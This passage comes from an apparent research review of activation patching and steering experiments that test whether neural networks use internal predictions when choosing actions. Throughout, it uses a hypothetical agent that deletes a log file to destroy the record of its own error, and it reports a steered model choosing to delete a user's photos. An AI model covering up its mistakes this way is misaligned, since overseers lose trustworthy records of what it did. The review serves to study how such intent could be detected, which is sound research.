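Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the patching to the fifth and seventh moves, which are again the network's own later moves. Patching the fifth move had a strong effect when the opponent's fourth move captured the piece that had just moved and the player's fifth move went to a new square, but almost no effect when the fifth move recaptured on the square where the opponent had just landed. Patching the seventh move had a small effect, and a probe predicted that move only slightly better than it did in an untrained network, so seven moves is probably close to the limit of the network's look-ahead.

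By contrast, patching the squares of the opponent's moves had little effect on the network's choice, even though a probe could read those moves accurately. The network may hardly use this information, or it may use it in a way that patching one square at a time does not disrupt.

Cruz also looked at about 600 puzzles with two promising first moves, each given a probability of at least 30% by the network. Patching the landing square of the rival line's third move often raised the probability of the main line's first move. This should happen if the network compares the two lines, since making one look worse makes the other look better by comparison. The result also matters for the guarantee edit because it suggests that a network can store the two futures separately enough for an edit to change only one of them. But the evidence is thin, because the groups of puzzles contained between 36 and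 111 examples and the effects were smaller than with a single line. Cruz also accepts that sophisticated pattern matching could explain the results.

### When the network looks ahead correctly and still plays something else

A network can compute a prediction correctly and still choose an action that goes against it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied puzzles that Leela gets wrong after apparently finding the answer. They passed the activations after each layer straight to the part of the network that scores moves, which shows what Leela would play if the remaining layers did nothing. They collected 8,648 difficult puzzles in which the right move ranked first at an intermediate layer but not in the final output. In 87.3% of these puzzles the solution involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network played a quiet move instead.

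Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests on these puzzles. Patching the third move's landing square again lowered the log-odds of the right first move, though somewhat less. A probe could still identify the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that Leela solved. The network has a separate output that estimates who will win. In 97.0% of the puzzles, this output gave the player a better chance after the right move than after the move Leela chose.

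The network had looked ahead normally, so something else must have determined the move. Sandmann and colleagues measured how strongly each layer favoured moves with effects such as protecting the king or reducing the opponent's threats, and found that the last layers favoured more cautious moves. They then steered the activations at layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. With this edit, which resembles devaluation, Leela solved 71.7% of the puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 extra puzzles and failed 129 that it had previously solved.

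They conclude that caution learned from ordinary games overrides the answers that Leela finds by looking ahead. This is plausible, but the steering result is weaker evidence for it than it seems. In the general set, the same edit solved 34.4% of the puzzles that Leela had not solved at *any* layer, so it must do more than stop caution from overriding answers that the network had already found. Most of the solutions to the overridden puzzles are checks and captures, and a general push towards aggressive moves would find many of them. Random directions helped much less, but they don't test this explanation because they don't specifically favour aggressive moves. A better comparison would use positions where the tempting sacrifice is a mistake.

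The log-file agent could have the same conflict. It might want the record gone and predict that deleting the log will erase it, but leave the log alone because its training made it cautious about deleting logs. If the researcher recorded only whether it deleted the file, an edit to the prediction would seem to do nothing. The researcher can still detect the prediction's influence by measuring the log-odds of deletion. In one of the chess puzzles, cutting the connection from the third move to the first lowered the right move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%, a fall of 1.79 in log-odds, although Leela would not have played it in either case.

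### Planning a rhyme

A language model writing a rhyming couplet can select the final word of the second line early and build the line towards it, or select a rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. One pair of prompts used the first line "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". They copied activations from the "fear" run into the "fright" run and checked whether the second line now rhymed with "fear".

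In the largest model of each family, a probe could read the second line's rhyme at the line break. But patching the line break worked in only one of the 14 models, Gemma-3-27B, where patching at layer 33 gave 63% of the second lines the donor's rhyme (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%). In this model, patching worked at the last word of the first line until around layer 30, and at the line break after that. In the other models, patching the line break did almost nothing. Most of them responded strongly when Ma and Rui patched the last word of the first line, so they seem to get the rhyme from that word when they produce it.

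The interval is wide because the experiment used only five pairs of prompts. To check the result, Ma and Rui steered the largest model in each family with directions averaged over 100 prompts per rhyme. They found the same difference between the models.

A model might still choose its rhyme early without writing the rest of the line to suit it. Hanna and Ameisen distinguish forward planning, where an internal representation of a later word causes the model to write that word, from backward planning, where the representation also causes the model to choose earlier words that lead up to it. They edited the rhyme features at the end of the first line in Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Forward planning improved with model size, and the largest model produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal success rate of about 60%.

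The edit also changed the words before the rhyme, but the replacements fit the new rhyme no better than the originals. Backward planning was therefore weak, though the larger models sometimes led into the rhyme with a short phrase, such as "in the" before "night". This is consistent with Ma and Rui's finding that Qwen3 models look back for the rhyme.

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, similarly say that a model plans a word only if suppressing the word's early representation changes the next word, changes something in between, and removes the planned word. Earlier researchers had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku planned the word "rabbit" for a couplet about a man who grabs a carrot. The much smaller Gemma-2-2B finished the same couplet with "habit" and showed no planning by this standard. It did plan in some programming tasks.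 In one, it wrote a comma because it was going to add an instruction to sort by the second item. When the researchers suppressed its representation of the "1" in that instruction, it closed the bracket instead.

All of these edits concern a word that the model itself will write. Like the chess experiments, they can show that an early choice depends on a later one, but not whether the model intends its words to affect a reader.

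### Moving the cheese

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, edited an agent that had learned to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the corner. The network has 128 grids of 16 × 16 activations about halfway through, and Mini and colleagues found 11 that track the cheese.

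Raising one of the 32,768 activations often drew the agent to the matching part of the maze, though it was hard to steer to some places. Moving the real cheese steered the agent better than editing all 11 grids, so the network must track the cheese in other ways too.

For a more careful test, the researchers copied the 11 grids from one maze into another and looked at the agent's most likely move at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. That move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in different places in the two mazes, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The 11% shows how much of the effect came from other differences between the mazes.

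Mini and colleagues also made a steering direction from the difference between the network's activations in a maze with cheese and in the same maze without it. Subtracting this direction made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect, perhaps because the network's representation of the cheese was already as strong as it could be. If an edit pushes a representation further in the direction it already points, finding no effect is only weak evidence that the representation doesn't influence behavior.

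These edits changed the network's representation of the cheese's current location, not of a predicted outcome or a later move. The network might use that location to predict where each route leads, or the cheese might simply attract the agent, as the food signal attracted the pigeon. Some of the agent's behaviour suggests attraction. Even after Mini and colleagues controlled for the number of steps to the cheese, the agent's straight-line distance from it helped predict whether the agent would go there. That distance doesn't affect how soon the agent could arrive, because the agent has to go around walls.

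### Changing the route of a box

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a small walled grid until each one is on a target. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that had learned to play without a built-in model of how the game works. They trained one probe to predict, for every square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another to predict the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Both probes could also predict "never". They did far better than probes trained on the visible board, so the network had computed something about the future that was hard to read from the current board.

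Bush and colleagues then built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They made 200 levels for the agent's own route and 200 for the route of a box by rotating and reflecting 25 designs of each type. To change the plan, they added the probe's direction for "never" to every square on the short route. They also added the direction for the first step of the long route until the agent had taken that step. An edit succeeded only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random directions of similar size.

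| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe directions | Agent's route, random directions | Box's route, probe directions | Box's route, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random directions worked surprisingly often, probably because almost any disturbance on the short route can send the agent the other way. Their success also varied widely from one set to the next, with a standard deviation of more than 30 percentage points for the agent's route, so testing only one random direction could easily give a misleading comparison. Even so, the probe directions did much better on average at every layer, and the agent had to follow the new route through to a solution, which is hard to explain by disruption alone.

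Editing the agent's route changed its later movements. Editing the box's route comes closest of these experiments to changing a predicted outcome, because the box's position is a fact about the world. But a box in Sokoban moves only when the agent pushes it, so a prediction that the box will go left is hard to tell apart from a plan to push it left. The box's original and edited routes also both end on a target. The experiment therefore shows that the agent's moves depend on the path it expects the box to take, but not that it pushes the box to get it onto the target.

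To test that, a researcher would have to change where the network predicts the box will end up without changing the pushes it plans. A removal edit would make the network predict that the box will stop short of the target, and a guarantee edit would make it predict that the box will get there without a push. To find directions for these edits, the researcher would need a version of the game in which boxes sometimes jam or slide by themselves, so that a probe could distinguish the prediction from the plan.

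## Checking that an edit changed a prediction and not just the answer

Even a direction found in this way could change the action for the wrong reason. Suppose a researcher edits the log-file agent to make it predict that the record will survive deletion, and the agent stops deleting the log. The edit may have removed the agent's reason to delete, or it may have directly lowered the probability of the word "delete", an effect called answer bias. Both lead to the same action in this case. To distinguish them, the researcher needs a case in which a changed prediction and answer bias would lead to different actions.

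### Editing a state that the network goes on to use

Shih and colleagues built such cases from a puzzle with known rules. Each state of the puzzle has a region, written as one of four letters, and a phase, written as P or R. The region depends only on which moves the player has made, while the phase also depends on their order. From a given region, each move either keeps or swaps the phase. The researchers fine-tuned the language model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B separately for two sets of rules, training it to write the region and phase after every move.

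They then edited the activations at the token for the current phase. Suppose the network has written P. They took the average activations for the same region with phase R, subtracted the average with phase P, and kept only the part of the difference along 16 directions in the 3,584-dimensional activation space. Adding this difference at layer 12 should make the network treat the phase as R, although the text still reads P. If the next move swaps the phase, an unedited network should write R, while an edited network should write P if it works from the edited phase.

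The model wrote the phase that followed from the edited state in 80% of cases under one set of rules and 91% under the other. Similar edits in random directions, or in directions outside the 16, produced that phase in about 2% of cases. Random output would have matched the edited state about half the time, since there were only two possible letters, so the control edits left the model working from the printed letter. The main edit therefore did more than disturb the network.

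An edit that only made the letter P more likely would also have succeeded in the example above, so the result could still have been answer bias. Shih and colleagues therefore kept the edited phase the same and changed the next move. If the network treats the phase as R, it should write P after a move that swaps the phase and R after a move that keeps it. If the edit only made P more likely, the network would write P both times. The network wrote the phase implied by the actual move more often than the phase implied by the other move, by 57 percentage points under the first set of rules and 68 under the second.

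Copied activations might also already contain the donor run's next answer. To check this, the researchers copied the phase from a real run whose next move had led to one letter into a run whose next move should lead to the other. The model gave the letter that matched the recipient run's move in 80% of cases under the first set of rules and 90% under the second. In the rest, it gave the donor run's letter.

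The results were clearer still in a second model, Mistral-7B, where the basic edit succeeded in 93% and 94% of cases. Together, the controls are strong evidence that the network used the edited phase as a phase. But the setting was favourable, because the researchers had trained the model to write the state in a fixed place and continue from there. The same edit did no better than chance in the original model or in a copy trained only to give final answers. An agent's prediction about a log file may not have a fixed place where it can be edited.

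### Steering that works only at an unnatural size

Shih and colleagues compared their edit with a common form of steering, in which the researcher finds the attention heads that contribute most to a task, averages their outputs over many prompts and adds the result to the network. On the puzzle, this steering produced the intended next phase in 64% of new cases under the first set of rules. But at most 13.4% of the steering vector's squared length lay within the 16 directions that held the phase, a difference between the two edits that the answers alone would not have shown.

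The researchers looked more closely at steering in two ordinary language tasks. Each prompt gave ten examples, such as English words with their Spanish translations, and then a new word. They also made a second version of each prompt with the translations shuffled, so the examples no longer showed the task. Steering was supposed to restore the right answer on the shuffled version.

For comparison, the researchers copied the final token's activations from the correct prompt into the shuffled one at a chosen layer and every later one. This made the models prefer the right answer on all 64 test prompts. The table shows how much of that effect other edits achieved when made only at the chosen layer.

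| Edit at one layer | Qwen2.5-7B, present to past tense | Llama-3.1-8B, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector, full size | 54% | 82% |
| Steering vector, natural size | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Activations from the correct prompt | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Vector for a different task, full size | 67% | −3% |
| Random direction, full size | 18% | −32% |

The natural size is the size of the difference between the activations for the correct and shuffled prompts at that layer. The full steering vectors were 77 times the median natural size in Qwen and 26 times in Llama, and they had almost no effect when scaled down to natural size. In Qwen, a vector for the wrong task worked at least as well as one for the right task, so even a large effect was weak evidence of what the vector represented.

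Natural-sized edits might still work, since the information about the task may have been at other tokens, or the network may have built it up over several layers. Shih and colleagues also chose settings where steering was effective, so the figures of 77 and 26 may not be typical. But the steering changed the answers without putting the network into the state it normally reaches at that layer. A researcher who steers a predicted consequence should therefore report the size of the edit relative to the natural difference between runs where the outcome follows and runs where it doesn't. If only a much larger edit works, the result is poor evidence about the network's own prediction.

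### Reversing the goal

In the puzzle, Shih and colleagues could change the next move and calculate what a network working from the edited state should write. A predicted consequence has no next move, but how an agent should respond to it depends on the agent's goal. A similar check for consequences could therefore keep the edited prediction fixed and reverse the goal in the agent's instructions. Shih and colleagues did not run this check.

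Suppose an agent playing a board game chooses between moves A and B with equal probability. An edit then makes its network predict that A will win. This should raise the probability of A if the agent has been told to win, and lower it if the agent has been told to lose. An edit that only favours the output "A" would raise the probability in both cases.

| What the edit does | Change in A when told to win | Change in A when told to lose | Contrast |
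|---|---|---|---|
| Changes a prediction that the network uses | +0.50 | −0.50 | 1.0 |
| Pushes directly towards "A" | +0.50 | +0.50 | 0 |

The contrast is the first change minus the second. Real edits will often both change the prediction and push directly toward an answer, and the earlier formula for an action's lead, (p₁ − p₀) × v + r, can separate the two effects. If an edit changes p₁ by Δ and adds a direct push of b, the lead changes by Δ × v + b. Reversing the goal replaces v with −v, so the change becomes −Δ × v + b. Half the contrast is therefore the effect of the prediction, and half the sum of the two changes is the answer bias. If the log-odds of A rise by 1.5 under one goal and fall by 0.5 under the other, the prediction accounts for 1.0 and the bias for 0.5.

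Shih and colleagues ran a related test on steering. They kept the task the same but changed which of two arbitrary labels stood for the correct answer, then split the effect of steering with the same arithmetic. If the steering vector had acted as a signal for the correct answer, its effect would have moved to the other label when the meanings changed. Instead, part of the effect stayed with the same label, and the part that followed the meaning was slightly negative in both models (−0.32 in Qwen and −0.25 in Llama). Without steering, Qwen followed the changed meanings in 93% of cases and Llama in 70%, so the models could mostly do the task. The experiment reversed the meaning of an answer, not the agent's goal, but it shows that the arithmetic can expose an edit that would otherwise seem successful.

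For the log-file agent, the researcher could write one set of instructions to make sure the record of the error is destroyed and another to make sure it survives. After a removal edit, the network should predict that the record will survive even if the agent deletes the log. The edit should therefore make deletion less likely under the first instructions and more likely under the second, where deleting the log no longer seems to conflict with the goal.

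This check works only if the agent can pursue both goals. If it refuses to destroy records, its probability of deletion may be too low to fall further. The edit must also change the prediction by the same amount under both goals. New instructions could alter how the network responds to the edit, so the researcher can use a probe to check this.

A contrast near 0 could also mean that the edit changed a later judgement, such as "this action serves my goal", instead of the prediction. That judgement should favour the action whatever the goal is, so its effect wouldn't reverse when the goal is reversed. The researcher could repeat the edit at an earlier layer.

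Passing the check shows that the network can use the edited prediction when its instructions mention the outcome, but not why the agent deleted the log on the original night, when nobody had told it to care about the record. To find that out, the researcher has to make the same edit under the original instructions.

### One answer to opposite questions

Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) show what a failed reversal can look like in *The Pain Axis*, a steering study. They averaged a network's activations over sentences about painful situations and subtracted the average over control sentences, some of which described fear or ordinary bodily sensations. They added the resulting direction to a fine-tuned version of Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion parameters, then had it choose between two buttons. One would delete the user's poems and the photos of their children, and the other would delete the user's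 spam folder. The model never chose to delete the photos without steering, but it did so 94% of the time with steering.

Tagliabue and colleagues don't interpret the steered model's choices as a preference for harm, because of its answers to two other questions. They asked which button would be "better" to press and which would be "worse", for this pair and three similar ones. The unsteered model always named the harmless button as better and the harmful one as worse. On 52% of prompts, the steered model named the harmful button both times. A model that had come to prefer harm should have named the harmful button as better and the harmless one as worse, and the steered model never did.

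The edit pushed the model towards the same answer even when the question called for the opposite one, which is a clear warning sign. This was not a full goal-reversal check, though, because the steering didn't target a prediction and the two questions are not goals.

It also shows that answer bias need not favour a particular word. The buttons' names varied between scenarios, but the steered model kept choosing the one described as destructive. Steering made it less likely to choose a button that turned on a desk lamp, so it wasn't simply favouring buttons that did something. An edit to the log-file agent could similarly push it away from every command that destroys something. Reversing the goal should reveal this bias, though renaming the commands wouldn't.

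In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) used the same kind of comparison to test whether models can report the pain direction. At a high steering strength, Llama-3.1-8B named pain in 37.8% of its reports about its own state and in 38.3% of its judgements of a neutral passage presented as someone else's writing. The steering apparently made the model write about pain whatever the question was, so its reports about its own state don't show that it had noticed the edit.

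### Pathways that the network normally leaves unused

An edit can also produce the right action through a part of the network that doesn't normally affect the decision. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows this with a small network that turns an input x into the three numbers (x, 0, x), multiplies them by 0, 2 and 1, and adds the results, so its output equals x. Only the third number carries x to the output, because the first is multiplied by 0 and the second is always 0. Changing the second number would still change the output.

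Suppose a researcher patches from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, but copies only the part of the difference that lies along a direction combining the first two numbers equally. The activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5. A correct edit would produce the same output, but here the third number hasn't changed. Instead, the difference in the first number, which doesn't affect the output, has changed the second number, which is normally zero.

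Makelov and colleagues found something similar in the language model GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete a sentence in which Mary and John go shopping and John gives milk to someone. The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. They used distributed alignment search, which learns a direction to patch by optimizing for a change in the answer. Patching one learned direction inside an MLP layer reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, but patching *all* of that layer's internal activations increased it by 8%.

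They suggest splitting a learned direction into a part that the next computation ignores and a part that it uses. If the second part alone works about as well as the full direction, the edit is unlikely to depend on a dormant pathway. In this MLP layer, using only the second part reduced the effect from 46.7% to 13.5%. For a direction in the residual stream, which they consider a real success, the effect fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

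In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that a good direction can fail this test. In the three-number network, copying only the third number from the run with input 5 gives the correct output of 5. But the direction for the third number also has a part that the next computation ignores, and without that part the output is only 1.8. They also regard the direction learned in GPT-2's MLP layer as a failure to find anything, because it changed which name the model preferred in at most 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had already responded to part of this objection. They say that the roles of the three numbers in their small network depend partly on how one describes it, but that in a real network the same redescription would have to mix different components.

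Wu and colleagues are right that the split can make a good edit look bad. A better warning sign in GPT-2 is that one direction had a much larger effect than the whole set of activations containing it. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains how this happens. When a researcher divides activations into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part approximately add up to the effect of patching the whole. So one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. In GPT-2, this would mean that the remaining activations change the answer by about −8 − 46.7 = −54.7%.

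A training method that rewards larger effects tends to select the part of the state with the strongest effect and leave out the parts that counteract it. In one example, a direction learned this way changed a small model's judgement of film reviews three times as much as replacing the entire final state did. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions to match the effect of replacing the whole state, most of the excess disappeared. Even the direction that Makelov and colleagues count as a success has a larger effect than patching the full residual stream (140.7% against 123.6%), so some of its effect may also come from the training.

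Before learning a direction for a predicted consequence, the researcher should patch the whole state at the same place, using runs that differ in that consequence. This patch requires no training, so it shows how large an effect the network's own activations can have there. If the learned direction has a much larger effect than the patch, the difference is not evidence that the direction isolates the prediction more cleanly.

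### Activations outside the natural range

Edited activations may be unlike anything the network normally produces, and dormant pathways are one danger of this. Even a mixture of two natural states can be unnatural. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of states that fill a circle of radius r. Taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the circle.

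Steering with averages can do the same. In another of their examples, a network has three units, each of which outputs 0 unless its total is positive. The network outputs class A if any unit is active and class B otherwise. The third unit's total is a + b − c − d, where a, b, c and d are activations. The natural states (a, b, c, d) are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B. The third unit's totals for these states are 0, 0, −1 and −2, so it is inactive in all four.

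The average for class A minus the average for class B is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this to the first class B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the third unit's total becomes 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5. The other two units remain inactive. The network now chooses class A, as intended, but only because of the third unit, which never responds to a natural example of class A.

Some unnatural activations are harmless because they differ from natural ones only in ways that later layers ignore. Others may seem harmless in one context but change the behaviour in another. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far an edit moves activations from their natural range and testing the edit in different contexts. They also adapted a training method to keep edited activations closer to natural ones. They note, however, that a small distance doesn't guarantee that the network used its normal mechanism.

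Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, show that distance from natural activations can be an unreliable warning that an edit succeeded for the wrong reason. They added hidden pathways to four language models, designed to stay inactive on every ordinary test prompt but respond to some edits. Since they could switch the pathways off, they knew which successful edits depended on them. They scored each warning measure by the chance that it would rank a success through a hidden pathway as more suspicious than a genuine one, so guessing would score 0.5. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", the distance to the nearest natural activation scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so the edits that succeeded through hidden pathways were, if anything, closer to natural activations than the genuine successes.

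An alternative test limits each unit downstream of the edit to the range it has in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measures how much support for the answer disappears. It scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the hidden pathway pushed individual units outside their normal range. When every unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. A version that also checked combinations of units helped in some of these cases, but not reliably, so passing the test does not prove that the edit worked through a normal mechanism.

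The problem was rare in most of the models that Liu and Chen had not modified. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits depended on units outside their usual range. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, about 30% of successes at the final token depended on such units when Liu and Chen prevented the learning method from using the main directions for a grammar task. A search that rewards success may therefore find an abnormal route when it can't use the normal one. The same could happen when a researcher looks for a prediction that the network doesn't have.

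### Backup components

Backup components can hide the effect of a good edit, unlike the faults described so far, which can make a useless edit look successful. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one attention layer in a language model, another layer increased its effect and partly compensated. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found similar repair after removing individual attention heads in several families of models. The repair was usually incomplete, varied widely between prompts, and sometimes overshot the original effect.

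If the log-file agent still deletes the log after a removal edit, later layers may have restored the original prediction. The researcher can check for this with a probe at those layers and, if the prediction has returned, could repeat the edit at several layers. In the translation task, copying activations at one layer had almost no effect, while copying them at all the remaining layers restored the right answer on every prompt.

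Patching through to the last layer also copies the donor run's answer. The researcher should stop patching before the network selects an action, and then apply the goal-reversal check to the repeated edit as well.

### General damage and better control edits

An edit may also change an action just by making the network work badly. The usual check is to test the edited network on unrelated tasks. Tagliabue and colleagues found that the steered 32-billion-parameter model answered 138 of 200 factual questions correctly, compared with 137 without steering. It also answered 99.6% of simple two-option questions correctly. The 72-billion-parameter version dropped from 100% to 76.5% on the two-option questions, so its choices between buttons are harder to interpret.

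The strength of the edit also affects the result. At half the usual strength, most of the smaller model's choices stayed close to normal. At one and a half times the usual strength, they depended on the positions of the buttons. Researchers should therefore test several strengths to check that the result doesn't depend on one lucky setting.

Control edits can also change the conclusion. In another version of the button experiment, pressing one button switched off the steering. The model was less likely to press the same button again when the steering switched off than when it stayed on. The difference was 58 percentage points with the pain direction and 52 points with a random direction, so the model was mostly responding to whether any steering was active rather than to relief from pain.

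As in the Sokoban experiment, one random direction isn't enough for a comparison. When a harmful button came with a promise to relieve the model's pain, 22 of 100 random directions led to at least as many harmful choices as the pain direction. In four comparisons without a promise of relief, no more than 5 of the 100 matched it, which is much better evidence that the pain direction mattered.

Ferrara uses a stricter control, adjusting the random directions until they change the next-token probabilities by the same average amount as the direction under study, to within 3%. A random direction matched only for length may disturb the network much less. For the log-file agent, the researcher could apply the same adjustment to a direction for a different prediction, such as whether the overnight job will finish on time. If that edit stops the deletion just as often, there is no reason to think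 the prediction about the record was responsible.

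## Predicted value and choice in language-model agents

Editing a network's prediction can test what it intends only if the network uses that prediction when it chooses. In 2026, several research groups tested whether language models that take actions do this. Most studied the value of an action, which is how well the agent can expect things to go if it takes that action. Value is broader than a single predicted consequence because it combines all the predicted outcomes with what each is worth. In the log-file example, deleting the log could have a value of 8 because the record disappears or because the disk has more space. Editing the value can therefore show that an agent compares its options, but not which outcome it wanted.

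### Probes that find the better action

*Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) studies the language models Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-OSS-20B in two tasks. In Grid, an agent has up to 24 moves to reach a goal on a 5 × 5 map. It sees only the four neighbouring squares at each step, but its prompt lists everything it has seen so far. In WebShop, an agent searches a simulated shop and gets a score from 0 to 1 for how well its purchase fits the customer's instructions.

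The agents often went back and forth without making progress. Qwen2.5-7B did this in 81.2% of its Grid runs and reached the goal in 12.6%. Luo and colleagues wanted to know whether the agents had failed to work out which action was better, or had worked it out and then taken a different one.

For Grid, they defined the value of a move as minus the number of steps left after it on the shortest known route, treating unseen squares as free. If moving up leaves 3 steps and moving left leaves 5, the values are −3 and −5. WebShop has no such formula, so they had the model continue from each product 40 times and averaged the scores. They trained linear probes on activations from the prompt, before the model wrote anything. The Grid probe estimated the value of all four moves, and the WebShop probe predicted which of two products had the higher average score.

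| Task and model | Probe and choice right | Only probe right | Only choice right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5-7B | 39.6% | 58.3% | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 62.2% | 37.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Grid, Qwen2.5-32B | 64.0% | 34.2% | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B | 40.4% | 43.9% | 8.3% | 7.4% |
| WebShop, GPT-OSS-20B | 42.5% | 39.8% | 12.7% | 5.0% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-32B | 40.4% | 39.8% | 9.5% | 10.3% |

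The probe was often right when the agent chose wrongly, and the reverse was much rarer. Luo and colleagues call this value-policy dissociation. The chess network did something similar when it found a winning sacrifice and then played a quieter move. These language models are much weaker than the best current agents, so the size of the gap may be different in those agents.

### Whose value does the probe find?

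The researchers trained the probe, but not the agent, on their own measure of value. The probe could therefore do better than the agent even if the network never estimated value, as long as the probe could work out value from other information in the activations. The activations contained plenty of such information. In GPT-OSS-20B, another probe could tell whether a square was free, blocked or unseen with 96.3% accuracy.

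Luo and colleagues addressed this by comparing their probes with simple rules. In Grid, the rule was to reduce the distance to the goal while ignoring obstacles. The probe ranked moves well even when a known obstacle made a detour necessary, so it wasn't just following that rule. A stricter comparison would train the same kind of probe on the written map. In WebShop, a rule based on the words a product shares with the instructions also performed well, so the evidence that the network estimates value is weaker there.

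A comparison by Okcu and colleagues clarifies this problem. They used their grid agent's activations to fit a value to each state, treating moves to higher-valued states as more probable. When they fitted the values to the best moves found by a planning program, the values predicted 96.0% of those moves in new cases. When they fitted them to the agent's own moves, using the same activations and procedure, the values predicted only 45.4%.

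Okcu and colleagues conclude that the agent's activations contain a clearer ranking of the moves than its behaviour shows. But the ranking may have come from the fitting procedure, which could learn many different sets of values from detailed information about each state. Part of the gap could also come from randomness in the agent's moves, which no set of values can predict.

Another problem with the WebShop measure is that it depends on what the model does after clicking. If the model tends to get lost after opening a particular product's page, that product will have a low value even if it is exactly what the customer wants. An agent that looks for the best match would then seem to ignore value, when it was judging products by a different standard.

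### Natural Value Transport

If the network uses the value the probe reads, changing that value should change the choice. Luo and colleagues first made the smallest edit that would change the probe's reading by the intended amount, but this edit had little effect on the choice at any layer.

One possible reason is that the direction a probe best reads a quantity from may differ from the direction in which activations move when the quantity changes. Suppose a network's first activation is value plus an unrelated quantity, and its second is the unrelated quantity alone. A probe can recover value by subtracting the second activation from the first, so its direction is (1, −1). But if value rises by 1 and nothing else changes, the activations change by (1, 0). An edit along the probe's direction also changes the second activation, which may disrupt the computation in later layers.

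Luo and colleagues therefore learned a direction from changes in activations that accompany differences in value. They call the method Natural Value Transport. It chooses B to minimise

Σ w × |Δh − B × Δv|² + λ × |B|².

For each pair of cases, Δv is the difference in value, Δh is the difference in activations, and w is the pair's weight. The last term keeps B small, which makes it less likely to fit coincidences. To change value by δv, the researcher adds α × B × δv to the activations, where α is a chosen strength.

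In the two-number network, suppose value and the unrelated quantity both rise by 1 in one pair, so the activations change by (2, 1). In another pair, value rises by 2 and the unrelated quantity falls by 0.5, so the activations change by (1.5, −0.5). If the pairs count equally and λ is 0, the first number in B is (1 × 2 + 2 × 1.5) / (1² + 2²) = 1, and the second is (1 × 1 − 2 × 0.5) / 5 = 0. The method recovers (1, 0), the change in activations when value alone rises by 1.

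For Grid, the researchers made pairs of prompts that differed only in whether one square was blocked, and kept those where the block changed the remaining distance for another move. They calculated Δv from the probe's estimates of those distances. For WebShop, each pair was two products on the same page, and Δv was the difference between their average scores. The pairs don't isolate value completely, because a blocked square also changes the network's map and two products differ in many ways. B can therefore include anything that tends to change along with value.

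The experiment measured how fast the log-odds of the action the probe ranked higher, compared with the alternative, rose as α increased from 0 to 16. Natural Value Transport raised them most consistently in the later layers. An edit of the same size along the probe's direction raised them only at some layers. Random edits and edits with the learned relationship shuffled did not consistently reproduce the effect, so the size of the edit alone can't explain it.

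### Better results, but for what reason?

Luo and colleagues then used the probe to pick a target action and Natural Value Transport to push the agent towards it. On 100 new Grid maps, this raised the success rate from 14% to 30% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 58% to 64% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 59% to 68% for Qwen2.5-32B. The edit changed 16.9% to 37.3% of decisions. Average WebShop scores rose from 0.473 to 0.501 for Qwen2.5-7B, from 0.417 to 0.458 for GPT-OSS-20B and from 0.358 to 0.452 for Qwen2.5-32B.

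The edits could have improved results even if the agents don't normally choose by value. The probe could already identify a good action most of the time, so any edit that could push an agent towards a given action should have helped. The Grid edit came at the last token of the prompt, in a fairly late layer, where a direction for "up is better" could just be a direction for answering "up". The random and shuffled controls can't rule out this answer bias, but a goal-reversal check could help detect it.

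The Grid researchers also replaced any proposed move into a known obstacle or off the map with the valid move that the probe rated highest. If the unedited runs didn't get the same replacements, these account for some of the improvement. For GPT-OSS-20B, the gain was only six maps out of 100, which could be due to chance.

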